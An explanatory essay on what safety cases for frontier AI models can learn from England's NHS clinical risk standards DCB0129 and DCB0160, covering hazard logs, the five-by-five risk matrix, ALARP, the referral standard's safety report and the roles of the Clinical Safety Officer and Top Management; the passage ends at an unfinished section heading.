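# What frontier AI safety cases can learn from the NHS clinical safety standards for health software

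## Safety cases, and the two fields compared

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear power stations and petrochemical plants must submit one to their regulators. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) also asks for one from the companies that make health software and from the hospitals and other care organisations that run it. Standard DCB0129 applies to the makers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software, and both require a named clinician to approve the safety case. Since 2024, developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have begun writing safety cases too, mostly without a law that requires them or a method that everyone accepts. The NHS scheme dates from 2009, so its record is evidence about what requiring safety cases achieves for software.

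### The wrong record on the screen

A doctor in an emergency department opens the prescribing system to order a drug and does not notice that the screen shows a different patient's record. The software may have loaded the wrong file, but it is more likely that the doctor was interrupted, opened a second patient's record to deal with a question, and did not switch back. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which somebody opened the wrong record, and a team let a patient in cardiac arrest die without treatment because they were following another patient's "do not resuscitate" order.

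Displaying the wrong record is a *hazard*, which the NHS standards define as a potential source of harm to a patient. In *Developing a Safety Case for Electronic Prescribing*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2019) analysed the hazards of a prescribing system in three English teaching hospitals. "Wrong patient selected" came first among their five categories, ahead of the wrong dose, route, time and choice of medicine.

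The standards define *risk* as the severity of harm to a patient combined with the likelihood of that harm (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018, *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?*). The likelihood is that of the harm, not of the hazard, so a wrong record could appear every week and still carry little risk if a pharmacist caught every bad order that followed. Severity is harder to assess. The clinicians, pharmacists and engineers in Jia's workshops struggled with it because a prescribing slip can do almost nothing to one patient and kill another. Their examples range from paracetamol given in place of another drug, with no detected symptoms, to a tenfold overdose of insulin.

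A *control* is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. One control for the wrong-record hazard is a photograph of the patient at the top of the screen. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied its effect on about 2.5 million orders in one Boston emergency department. They counted near misses, which they defined as orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then re-entered, identically, for a different patient. The rate was 186 per 100,000 orders without a photograph and 133 with one. The photographs were not randomly assigned, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

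The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after the controls. In Boston, more than two-thirds of the near misses were still happening with the controls in place.

Some controls that sound sensible do not reduce risk. In 2016 a US federal guide to electronic records recommended that software let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. A randomised trial and several weaker studies found that this limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians worked around it by borrowing colleagues' log-ins or giving orders aloud, and that the revised guide dropped the recommendation. Any safety case that relied on the limit would have included a false claim of reduced risk.

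### How low is low enough

The usual British test of whether a residual risk is small enough to accept is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about an employee's death. The court told the mine owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave the risk alone only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to it.

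ALARP favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure fails if it costs more than it is worth. Under ALARP, the owner may still have to adopt such a measure, and the bigger the risk, the bigger the excess cost the owner has to bear. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the workplace safety regulator's guide for its own staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

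The Boston photographs are an easy case. The department bought six handheld devices and accessories for less than $1,600 and expected upkeep to cost about $1,000 a year, plus some staff time. A hospital with a similar error rate would struggle to call that cost grossly disproportionate. It would have a much better argument for refusing to have a second doctor check every order.

In practice the weighing applies to a middle band of risks. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries, describes three regions of risk. Some risks are so grave that nobody may run the system, and others are so slight that nobody need do more. Those in between are tolerable only once further reduction is impracticable or grossly disproportionate in cost. Even for these, inspectors compare the controls in place with recognised good practice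 and seldom start from a calculation. Where a technology is too new for good practice to exist, HSE expects the operator to follow whatever practice does apply and then work out from first principles what more to do. A developer of a new kind of AI model would usually be in that position.

Some critics object on ethical grounds that ALARP treats certain preventable accidents as acceptable. They pressed this objection when British Rail's cost-benefit analysis came out against fitting automatic train protection across the network. ALARP's place in the NHS scheme is also less secure than people often assume. According to the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, it appears in the guidance to the two standards but not in the specifications, which use a related test. Habli and colleagues explain that the specifications allow an organisation to accept a residual risk that falls within a target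 it set beforehand, or a higher risk if further control is impracticable and the clinical benefits outweigh the risk. Unlike the weighing in *Edwards*, the second option takes account of the system's benefits.

### Telling people what to build, or asking them to argue

Safety law can work in two different ways. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, compared them in his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996). In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later Parliament required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. This rule is prescriptive because it names a specific feature, which an inspector can check by counting the shafts.

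The second way followed an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough in 1974, which killed 28 people, and a release of toxic chemicals at Seveso in Italy two years later. Regulations introduced in 1984 required each chemical manufacturer to prepare a safety case showing that it had identified its major hazards and had adequate controls for them, instead of specifying which equipment to fit. The reasoning was that major accidents tend to happen when several factors coincide, and the same combination is unlikely to occur twice.

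Cullen saw merit in both specific and goal-based rules. With a specific rule, people know what the law requires and a breach is easy to prove. But such a rule becomes outdated, cannot cover every situation and may weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. The one-record limit is a small hospital example, though it was a recommendation and not a law. It specified a feature based on the best opinion of the day, and later evidence did not support it. Under a goal-based rule, a hospital could use photographs instead if it could show that they worked.

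But it would also leave a hospital free to argue badly, and safety would then depend heavily on whoever reads the argument. Wilkinson (2002), an offshore safety regulator, insists in *Safety Cases* on a competent and independent authority with the power to stop the activity. Under the British offshore regime, the operator's case becomes binding once the regulator accepts it, and running the platform in any other way is an offence. Such oversight takes considerable resources, and Sujan and colleagues found regulators short of staff and often without clear criteria for what makes a case convincing. They cite one American scholar who opposed importing the British regime into the US petrochemical industry because the regulator there lacked the resources to run it.

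### From reactors to hospital software

The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. Parliament passed a licensing law for nuclear sites after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and histories of the method usually date the formal safety case from that law's 1965 revision. A standard condition of a site licence requires the licensee to produce and maintain a safety case. Chemical plants followed in 1984, and offshore oil and gas in 1992, after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 killed 167 men. The railways followed in 1994, as much because of privatisation as accidents, since many separate companies now had to run trains safely over the same track. The Ministry of Defence added safety cases to its procurement standard in 1996.

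Health software took its version largely from defence. In 2004 the National Patient Safety Agency reviewed the NHS's huge national computing programme and found no formal risk assessment and no formal system for managing clinical safety. In 2009 the NHS body in charge of the programme issued two standards, one for manufacturers and one for healthcare organisations, drawing on the defence standard and an international one for safety-related electronics. Safehand (2016) recalls that clinicians found them overwhelming, uptake was slow and applying them took an experienced safety engineer, until a revision some years later made them easier to use. The current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, which gives the spread of AI into clinical settings as one reason for revising them again. The official web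 entry for DCB0129, the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a public consultation on both standards.

Safety cases spread from industry to industry without proof that they work. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because it seemed clearly better to spell out the reasoning about safety than to leave it implicit. An evaluation of the chemical regulations found no direct evidence that they had lowered the risk of accidents. Aircraft certification has an extremely good safety record and does not require safety cases. A study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand found that the industry still regarded safety cases as the most effective approach, though this finding only shows the industry's opinion.

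One notorious safety case failure involved a Nimrod aircraft that the Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave was scathing about the aircraft's safety case. The ministry had outsourced the work in 2004–05, and Haddon-Cave (2017) wrote in *Zen and safety cases* that the exercise "produced a large amount of paper". This is called *paper safety*, meaning documents that satisfy a requirement but have little effect on how safe the system is. The nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors now has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case.

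### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The *claim* is what its writers want the reader to believe, for instance that a prescribing system is safe to use in a particular emergency department. The *evidence* consists of test results, incident data and analysis. The *argument* explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, and is the easiest part to leave out.

A hospital might claim that it has controlled the wrong-record hazard and cite the Boston study of patient photographs as evidence. The fall from 186 to 133 is real, but it compares orders with a photograph on screen to orders without one. Even in the study's last four months, only 46% of orders had a photograph on screen. So the hospital has to explain what share of its patients will have a photograph, why its clinicians should respond as those in Boston did, and what will catch the errors that get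 through. A reviewer can challenge each of these steps, but has much less to challenge if the case is only a claim with a study attached.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation starts from a top-level claim (a "goal") and branches down through strategies and smaller goals to the evidence, with context and assumptions noted at the side. Claims, Arguments, Evidence uses only the three elements in its name, linked in the same order. Habli and colleagues used Goal Structuring Notation to draw the argument that the NHS standards leave implicit: the software is safe to use in its care setting because the team has gone through the risks in its hazard log (the running record of hazards and their controls) and every residual risk is acceptable and being managed. A diagram helps readers find weak steps in the argument but does not strengthen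 them.

### Why AI developers took up the method

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. A frontier safety case usually concerns severe harms, such as the model helping someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

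Interest in the method grew quickly in 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace it to two early papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Both proposed safety cases for frontier models and justified the idea by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. The British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and the leading developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. The method is attractive because nobody yet knows which features would make a frontier model safe. A regulator would struggle to write an equivalent of the two-shaft rule, but it could ask a developer for a safety argument straight away.

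Feakins and colleagues point out that the justification for safety cases in AI rests on their use in older industries, so it no longer holds if developers adopt the name without the techniques. They think this is already happening. Aerospace engineers argue for safety from decisions they made throughout the design, with testing as one step among many, while frontier safety cases have mostly argued from tests on a finished model.

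Older high-risk industries such as nuclear power are an awkward comparison for frontier AI, because a reactor stays in place for decades under a specialist regulator. Health software is closer to AI in several respects. One organisation makes it and another uses it, and it changes often. It also entered a sector where Sujan and colleagues judged safety management less mature than in traditional high-risk industries and found no shared idea of acceptable risk. Much the same could be said of AI developers. The comparison is limited, because the NHS standards deal with harm to patients from products with a defined clinical purpose, whereas a frontier model's uses and potential harms are not confined in this way.

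There is also no control group of NHS organisations working without the standards, and in 2016 Sujan and colleagues could find no published information on whether the scheme had reduced risk. Much of the research comes from a small group of researchers. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York led the study of NHS practice and also worked on the cross-industry review, the prescribing safety case and the critique of frontier safety cases. The NHS record therefore probably cannot show how many patients the mandate has protected. It can show whether organisations under a mandate write the safety cases at all, and whether writing them changes anything in the software or on the ward. These more basic questions matter to any government thinking of requiring the same from AI developers.

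## From hazard to safety argument under the NHS standards

DCB0129, now at version 4.2, consists of a specification that sets the requirements and implementation guidance that interprets them. *Clinical risk management standards*, published by NHS Digital when it ran the scheme, left each manufacturer to decide how to meet the requirements, so DCB0129 is mostly a goal-based rule in Lord Cullen's sense. It prescribes an order of work rather than design features such as a photograph at the top of the screen. The manufacturer must define the system, look for hazards, rate them, control them, check the controls and keep watching after release.

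Outsiders seldom see that work, and Habli and colleagues remarked on the lack of public examples of credible safety cases for health software. One public document is the clinical safety report for the *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019) from the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), which develops standards for what health records should contain. This standard covers the referral that a family doctor (GP) sends to a hospital consultant. PRSB's page on the standard lists 20 sections, six of them mandatory, including the reason for referral and the patient's allergies. The safety report describes 34 hazards that could arise when people use the standard.

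The example is imperfect because the referral standard is a set of headings and definitions, not a product a hospital could install. PRSB accepts that DCB0129 therefore applies to it only in part. Suppliers who build the headings into their software must still apply DCB0129 in full, and organisations that deploy the software must apply DCB0160.

A hospital trust's procedure helps with steps that a set of headings cannot show, such as testing a control. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust (TEWV) cares for people with mental health needs, learning disabilities or autism. Its *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) tells staff how to follow DCB0160, which covers much the same stages as DCB0129 but for the organisation using the software.

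### Scope, intended use and bought-in parts

Under requirement 4.2, the manufacturer must define the system and its intended use before anyone looks for hazards, because the danger depends on the use. A blank allergy field, for example, matters much more in software that doctors use to prescribe than in software that books appointments.

TEWV's staff begin by asking five questions about a product. Does it connect to a national system? Does it influence how patients get access to services? Does it hold part of the clinical record? Could wrong information from it mislead a professional? Could care suffer if the information were missing or the product went down? A yes to any of these means the product needs a safety case, so little clinical software is exempt.

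Within a product, though, TEWV considers leaving some functions out of the assessment, including those that could harm only staff, those that could harm patients only very indirectly or in highly unusual circumstances, and those that would be harmful only if used maliciously. Other departments handle security and privacy. The team has to record its reasons for each exclusion and keep the decision under review. PRSB chose a different scope, and its 34 hazards include the distress of a patient whose sexual health history appears on a shared record.

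Requirement 2.5 covers third-party products that a manufacturer incorporates in its system. According to TEWV, the manufacturer must consider these products in its own risk assessment. The original supplier is unlikely to have assessed them for use in healthcare, and later updates or patches can bring new risks. TEWV therefore tells its staff to confirm that the manufacturer's safety documents cover third-party products, and to check how far the contract makes the manufacturer responsible for risks from updates as well as from the first delivery.

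A language model that a health software company licenses from an AI developer would be a third-party product of this kind. The health software company would have to assess the model, though it probably knows much less about it than the developer does. In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asked whether the standards should extend to integration with third-party systems and accountability for risks that pass from one system to another.

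### Finding the hazards

Under requirement 4.3.1, the manufacturer must identify and document the "known and foreseeable hazards" to patients in both normal and fault conditions. PRSB's hazard 27, for example, is a system failure that leaves clinicians unable to record anything, with no fallback. A patient may also come to harm in normal conditions, when the software does what its designers intended. In hazard 3, for example, the referral form has too many headings, so a clinician finds it burdensome and omits something important. A test for bugs would not find this hazard.

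TEWV looks for hazards using the Structured What-If Technique. The CSO, the clinician responsible for the safety documents, runs a workshop at which the manufacturer demonstrates the product to clinicians, project and IT staff, and patients or carers. The group breaks the clinical process into single tasks and tests a list of prompt words against each one. For the task "send the referral" and the word "late", the group would ask what could delay a referral, what the delay could do to the patient and what would catch it. For a subject that needs more rigour, the CSO can use other methods, such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines the ways each part or step could fail.

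PRSB's hazard workshop was a 90-minute web meeting of three GPs, one of whom was the CSO. It started from a draft adapted from the hazard log of an earlier project on transfers of care, and PRSB also drew on a multidisciplinary workshop, an online survey and reviews by suppliers and expert users. Reusing a log is sensible, since many hazards are common to all clinical records, but it makes it easy to stop thinking about each entry. Hazard 20, a referral to the wrong department, has word for word the same stated cause as hazard 19, a delayed referral, and that cause does not fit hazard 20. For ten of the 11 hazards specific to referrals, including a failure to arrange a translator or wheelchair access, the log lists the same first effect, that clinicians are unaware of the patient's care needs.

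The problem is wider than one report. Habli and colleagues held three workshops with 34 clinicians and engineers to study how people apply the standards. They credited the scheme with being systematic and involving clinicians, but called for deeper and clearer hazard analysis. Two of the five researchers worked in clinical safety at NHS Digital, so the criticism came partly from the scheme's own staff.

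PRSB's hazard 7, "Misidentification of patient", can serve as an example for the remaining steps. Its cause is that the patient's NHS number, a unique identifier, is unknown or mistyped. The effect is that the patient may not receive appropriate treatment.

The slip in the emergency department, where a doctor works in the wrong patient's record, appears elsewhere in PRSB's list as one of two causes of hazard 23, in which incorrect patient details lead to a missed appointment. In their prescribing study, Jia and colleagues treated selecting the wrong patient as a hazard in its own right. Both choices are legitimate, because a chain of events leads from the first slip to the harm and each team decides which event to call the hazard. The number of hazards in a log is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the system is.

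### The five-by-five matrix

Requirement 4.4 is to estimate each hazard's severity and likelihood, and the resulting clinical risk. PRSB used a five-by-five grid of severity and likelihood. Its severity levels depend on how bad the harm is and whether it affects one patient or several.

| Severity | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | (none) | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury without early recovery |
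| Major | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury without early recovery | Severe injury with early recovery; severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with early recovery; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without early recovery; significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury without early recovery; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with early recovery; minor upset; inconvenience |
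| Minor | Minor injury with early recovery; minor upset; inconvenience; anything negligible | (none) |

The second table defines the likelihood levels and gives the score for each combination.

| Likelihood | Meaning | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Certain or almost certain | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | Not certain, but to be expected in most cases | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
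| Medium | Possible | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | Could occur, but usually will not | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | Negligible or nearly so | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The safety report for the *111 Referral Standard*, which covers referrals from the NHS 111 telephone service, uses almost identical likelihood definitions and the same style of severity scale. A shared grid should make scores comparable between reports, but there are several reasons to be careful with the scores.

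The likelihood levels have no denominator. "Possible" could mean possible for each referral, for each patient or for each year of use. At the Boston rate of 133 wrong-patient near misses per 100,000 orders, a near miss has a nearly negligible chance of occurring on a single order but is almost certain over a month in a busy department. The likelihood of resulting harm also depends on the denominator, so a team could justify very different rows of the table with the same data.

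The scores are also coarse. A hazard that could kill one patient is rated Major. A control that lowers its likelihood from medium to low may save lives, but the score stays at 3. At the top of the scale, two deaths and 200 deaths are both rated Catastrophic.

Severity is also a matter of judgement, as Jia's workshops found. Almost any hazard in health software could kill somebody in extraordinary circumstances, so TEWV has its staff rate the typical, real-world case. Without some such rule, nearly every hazard would land in the two right-hand columns and the matrix would no longer help set priorities. However, the rule means that the score may not reflect a rare fatal outcome.

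### Criteria fixed at the start

A hazard's score is useful only once someone has decided which scores are acceptable. Under requirement 3.2.1, the manufacturer sets those criteria in a clinical risk management plan at the start of the project, and under requirement 5.1 it judges each hazard against them. If it set the criteria later, a team that had spent a year on a product and found a hazard scoring 3 would have an incentive to decide that 3 was acceptable.

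PRSB's report defines each risk rating from 1 to 5. A 1 needs no further action. A 2 is tolerable where the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit. A 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A 4 or 5 is unacceptable and requires eliminating the hazard or reducing the risk. The report uses the same wording for 4 and 5, so the difference between them has no practical consequence.

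The test for a 2 is an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, which is less demanding than ALARP. TEWV accepts low and moderate residual risks as they stand. It applies ALARP to "significant" risks, the middle of its scale, and accepts them if there is evidence that staff have reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. It accepts high and very high risks only in exceptional cases, where the clinical benefits justify them. Two organisations can therefore follow the standards and judge the same hazard by different tests, because the standards require criteria but largely leave each organisation to decide what they are.

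PRSB expects software developers and implementers to reduce each risk to a score of 2, "or better than human transcription alone". The second option compares the software with what clinicians did before it, which is often easier to measure than an absolute level of risk. But under that option, a dangerous system would pass if it replaced a slightly more dangerous one.

### Controls, and the hazards they create

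Under requirement 6.1, a manufacturer choosing controls must check whether each one creates new hazards. PRSB's list illustrates why, although the report does not connect the entries. Hazard 1 is critical data missing because nobody recorded them, and its control is to add headings and fields that prompt for the data. More headings lead to hazard 3, a form so long that people skip parts of it. One control for that is to have the software fill in fields automatically wherever possible. Automatic filling leads to hazard 6, in which superfluous information hides what the consultant needs to see, and is also a cause of hazard 28, the sensitive history on a shared record. One of the controls for hazard 6 is to encourage clinicians to review what the software has filled in, which restores some of the work that automatic filling was meant to save.

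PRSB lists three controls for hazard 7, the misidentified patient. The NHS number should identify the patient, as the National Patient Safety Agency recommends. The software should obtain the number from the NHS's central demographic service. Clinicians should be encouraged to use that service to check who the patient is. With these controls, PRSB gives the hazard a residual score of 3.

Seven of the 25 cells in the matrix contain a 3. They range from an almost certain inconvenience for one patient to a negligible chance of several deaths. The report does not give the severity and likelihood behind the score, so a reader cannot tell which of the seven PRSB meant.

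Suppose a supplier building the referral form rates the hazard from scratch. If its team thinks a mix-up could kill one patient and that such harm is possible, the hazard has Major severity and medium likelihood, which scores 3. Linking the software to the demographic service might cut the likelihood to low, but the score would still be 3. Only a very low likelihood would bring it to 2. If the team instead follows TEWV's rule and rates the typical case, which it takes to be a severe injury with early recovery, the severity is Considerable. Medium likelihood then scores 3 and low likelihood scores 2. The same control therefore makes the risk tolerable if the team rates the typical case, but leaves it undesirable if the team rates the possible death.

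If no practicable control brings the risk within the criteria, the manufacturer must weigh the clinical benefits of the intended use against the residual risk under requirement 6.2. At TEWV, the question then goes to Top Management, the people accountable for the system, which the trust expects to happen only in exceptional circumstances. If the benefits do not justify the risk, the CSO recommends against deployment until there are further controls.

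Requirement 6.3.2 then calls for a check that each control exists, and requirement 6.3.3 for a separate check that it works. To check that controls exist, TEWV traces each one in the log to evidence such as a configuration decision, a test script, training material or a written procedure, except where the control is a simple statement of fact about the product's architecture or intended use. To check that they work, it relies on testing with users and on monitoring after the system goes live, and the results go into the Clinical Safety Case Report.

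Evidence for the first check is much easier to produce. A training manual proves that the hospital wrote one, but not that it reduces the risk. The limit of one open patient record at a time would have passed 6.3.2 at any hospital that switched it on, but the trials described earlier suggest that it would have failed 6.3.3. The Boston photograph study is the sort of evidence that 6.3.3 calls for, but few suppliers could run a study that large for each control in a log of 34 hazards, especially before release. In practice, much of the proof that controls work therefore has to come from live use.

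### What "initial risk" means

A hazard log normally rates each hazard twice, once for the initial risk and once for the residual risk. The difference should show how much the controls reduced the risk. Safehand, which teaches more than 25 courses a year on the standards, reports that the question of what belongs in the initial rating always comes up, and that the hazard log columns for it vary enormously between organisations.

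It traces the confusion to the wording. NHS England's hazard log template has a field for "existing controls". The specification does not define the term, but the guidance describes it as measures "currently in place" that will remain after implementation and count towards the initial rating. The definition of initial risk refers instead to "retained" control measures, a term that is also undefined.

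Taken literally, this has two odd results. The decision to go live depends on the residual rating, which would be based on measures that are not yet in place. And once the organisation introduced those measures, they would count as existing controls, so they would lower the initial risk, although one would expect them to lower the residual risk.

Safehand counts as existing controls whatever the clinical setting already provides given the product's intended use, such as professional training and common procedures. Everything else is an additional control and affects only the residual rating. TEWV has nearly the same rule. The hazard log of NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, however, has no separate column for new controls, and its "Existing Controls / Mitigations" column comes after the initial rating and just before the residual one. NHS's *Clinical Safety Case Report* for 111 referrals lists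 under a single mitigation heading both what services can already do, such as looking up a patient's medicines in a national summary record, and what the new standard adds, which is a field for a link to further records. The residual score of 2 reflects both, so readers can't tell how much the new standard contributed to it.

In a hypothetical hospital, receptionists already check each patient's name and date of birth. Without that check, a fatal mix-up would have a high likelihood and score 4. With it, the likelihood is low and the score is 3. New software reduces the likelihood to very low and the score to 2. A team that includes the existing check in its initial rating records a fall from 3 to 2, while a team that leaves it out records a fall from 4 to 2 for the same software. Anybody who collected hazard logs to find out how much risk the software removes, or which suppliers reduce it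 most, would also be measuring differences in how teams set the initial rating.

PRSB's report avoids the problem by giving only the residual scores and leaving the initial ratings to a separate hazard log, so its readers cannot see what difference the controls made. NHS England asked in its 2026 consultation which terms in the standards need clarifying, and Safehand has suggested these two terms.

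### After release

Requirement 7.2 obliges the manufacturer to monitor the system once it is in use, and requirement 7.3 covers modifications, which can introduce hazards missing from the original analysis. At TEWV, staff assess warnings received through the IT service desk and clinical incident reports, and update the safety documents. Residual risks that need monitoring go into the trust's general risk register, each with a named owner. A safety case that has not been updated for 12 months gets a routine update.

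NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists in the first half of 2025. The groups wanted stronger monitoring after implementation, and all of them found gaps in the standards' scope, including modern development practice and the governance of AI. One reason NHS England gives for reviewing the standards is that developers now tend to release small changes continuously instead of designing, building and delivering a system in a single sequence. A safety case suits the older approach better because there is one finished system to argue about. A company that ships an update every week has to decide each time whether the old argument still holds. NHS England has asked whether the standards should accommodate continuous releases.

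### The log, the case and the report

A small set of documents records this work. The clinical risk management plan (requirement 3.2) contains the criteria and the schedule. The hazard log (3.3) lists each hazard with its causes, effects, controls and ratings, and people add to it for as long as the system is in use. The safety case (3.4) is the argument and its evidence, and the Clinical Safety Case Report presents it as it stands at a particular point, such as before a release. The clinical risk management file (3.1) contains all of these documents.

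The documents also connect the two standards. TEWV asks the supplier for its hazard log and Clinical Safety Case Report as soon as possible after signing the contract. The trust uses the supplier's log as one input to its own search for hazards, and the CSO adds the findings from the review of the supplier's documents to the trust's own report.

The safety case is distinct from the hazard log, though people often mistake the log for it. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a protocol for a study of AI in emergency calls, compares a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper. The log is closer to the results section. The protocol describes the usual safety argument as risk-based, meaning that it has to show that the team has understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. A compliance-based approach would instead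 treat a product as safe because its makers had followed certain technical standards.

For the misidentified patient, the log entry lists three controls and a risk rating of 3. A safety argument would have to include reasons why those controls are enough. Its claims might be that the software displays the name and date of birth for the number typed, that clinicians in user tests noticed when these did not match the patient, and that patients without a number go through a manual check. It would also need to include the test results and a statement of what the tests left out.

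The nearest thing to an argument in PRSB's report is its summary safety statement. In outline, PRSB identified the hazards through wide consultation, then either reduced each risk through the design of the standard or passed it to implementers with guidance. All 11 hazards specific to referrals score 2 or less, which PRSB considers broadly acceptable. Other hazards score 3, which is acceptable only where further reduction is impractical, and the report does not show that it is impractical for any of them.

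The figures are unreliable as well. Of the 14 hazards that are generic or concern mental health, the executive summary lists seven as scoring 2 or less and seven as scoring 3. The closing statement gives seven and eight, which makes 15, while the entries themselves give six and eight. These errors need not endanger a patient, but the statement went through three approvals or reviews and apparently nobody checked the counts.

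PRSB's table of compliance with DCB0129 has a similar weakness, in that it records compliance without giving the safety argument. PRSB answers yes to every requirement listed except monitoring after deployment, which it calls unnecessary for a professional standard. For the weighing of benefits (6.2) and the implementation of controls (6.3), it refers the reader to the list of hazards, which contains no weighing of benefits and no test of any control. The table has no row for third-party products, and its introduction still names another project, on emergency care discharge summaries.

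The last nine hazards show how documentation can transfer risk from one organisation to another. PRSB judged them matters for implementation, outside the scope of its project. The report gives each a residual score but no mitigation, and refers developers to guidance in the separate log. Six of the nine score 4 or 5, which the matrix classes as unacceptable. Hazard 34, for instance, scores 5. If a doctor records an allergy under a diagnosis code, the prescribing software may fail to recognise it and give no warning about a drug the patient cannot take.

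The system failure in hazard 27 also scores 5. On a strict reading, a hazard scores 5 only if at least one death or comparable harm is almost certain, or if several are expected. It seems more likely that the scorers rated how often computer systems fail, although the standards require them to rate how often the failure harms someone.

It was reasonable in itself to pass these hazards on, since a set of headings cannot prevent a server outage. PRSB wrote that its guidance on the hazards should become requirements for implementation. That would depend on each supplier and hospital finding the guidance, adding the hazards to its own log and lowering their scores. NHS Digital's clinical safety group approved the report on 8 January 2019 with the six unacceptable scores in it.

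## Who approves, who accepts the risk, and what the law requires

The NHS standards separate approving a safety document, such as PRSB's, from accepting the risk it describes. A clinician approves the document. In a hospital, the people who run the organisation decide whether to go ahead and are responsible for the remaining risk.

### The Clinical Safety Officer

Makers of health software and the organisations that deploy it must each have a Clinical Safety Officer (CSO). NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a guide for general practices, describes the CSO as a senior clinician who is trained in clinical risk management and currently registered with a professional body. Doctors register with the General Medical Council, and nurses with the Nursing and Midwifery Council.

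Requirement 2.3 of DCB0129 sets out the role of the Clinical Safety Officer (CSO), who must approve the clinical risk management plan (3.2.2), every version of the hazard log (3.3.2) and every Clinical Safety Case Report (3.5.2). The plan is probably the most important, because it contains the criteria for acceptable risk. A CSO who approves lax criteria at the start will have little ground for objecting later to risks that meet them. Approving the hazard log takes the most work, since each product update may need a new approval.

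These approvals are not an independent check. Under the guide, the CSO should carry out or oversee the hazard workshops and evaluate the evidence that the controls work, so the person who approves a hazard log has often helped write it, as at PRSB and TEWV.

The role of Clinical Safety Officer (CSO) is unusual. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires a suitable clinician on the risk management team but not a CSO. NHS England's requirements for suppliers, *Clinical Safety v1.0.0*, treat the post as essential, and a company without a CSO cannot be recognised as compliant.

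A small general practice may have no qualified staff. The guide suggests that it ask for help from the body that commissions its services or from its primary care network, a group of neighbouring practices. The regional NHS board may also do some of the DCB0160 work, but the practice remains responsible for it.

### What professional registration adds

Registration makes the CSO answerable to a body outside the organisation. The GMC can suspend doctors or strike them off, and an employer can neither order nor prevent this. A CSO who knowingly approved a misleading report would risk losing the right to practise as well as a job. A CSO under pressure to sign can also point to a professional duty that the employer did not set and cannot waive. People who approve safety cases at AI companies do not need such a registration.

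The protection has limits. Professional regulators do not routinely read safety cases, and would probably hear of a bad one only through a complaint, perhaps after a patient had been harmed. Registration is evidence of fitness to practise medicine or nursing, but an excellent cardiologist may know very little about how software fails, which is why the guide asks for separate training. The organisation also chooses and pays the CSO, and can replace them.

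The standards also don't give the CSO an explicit veto over release. A CSO who refuses to approve a report leaves the organisation without a document that the standard requires. This gives the CSO leverage, but how much depends on what happens to organisations that breach the standard. TEWV's CSO recommends against deployment rather than forbidding it, and managers can reject that recommendation. A CSO is therefore not the independent authority that Wilkinson wanted for offshore safety cases.

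### Top Management and the residual risk

Top Management must provide the resources for clinical risk management and name the CSO. In a deploying organisation, Top Management must also authorise the deployment and accept the residual risk (DCB0160, requirement 2.2.2).

One good reason to leave risk acceptance to managers is that many controls require money or staff time, and few CSOs have much of either to allocate. If a risk is acceptable only because reducing it further is impracticable, the people who could fund the reduction should make that judgement. A chief executive who has accepted a specific risk will also find it harder to dismiss a later accident as a technical matter for the IT department.

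The weakness is that Top Management may badly want the system to go live. It may have signed the contract and promised a date, and it also sets the CSO's budget. Its acceptance means little unless it understands the risk, but busy directors are likely to rely on a summary, which may be as unreliable as PRSB's.

### From the maker's case to the hospital's

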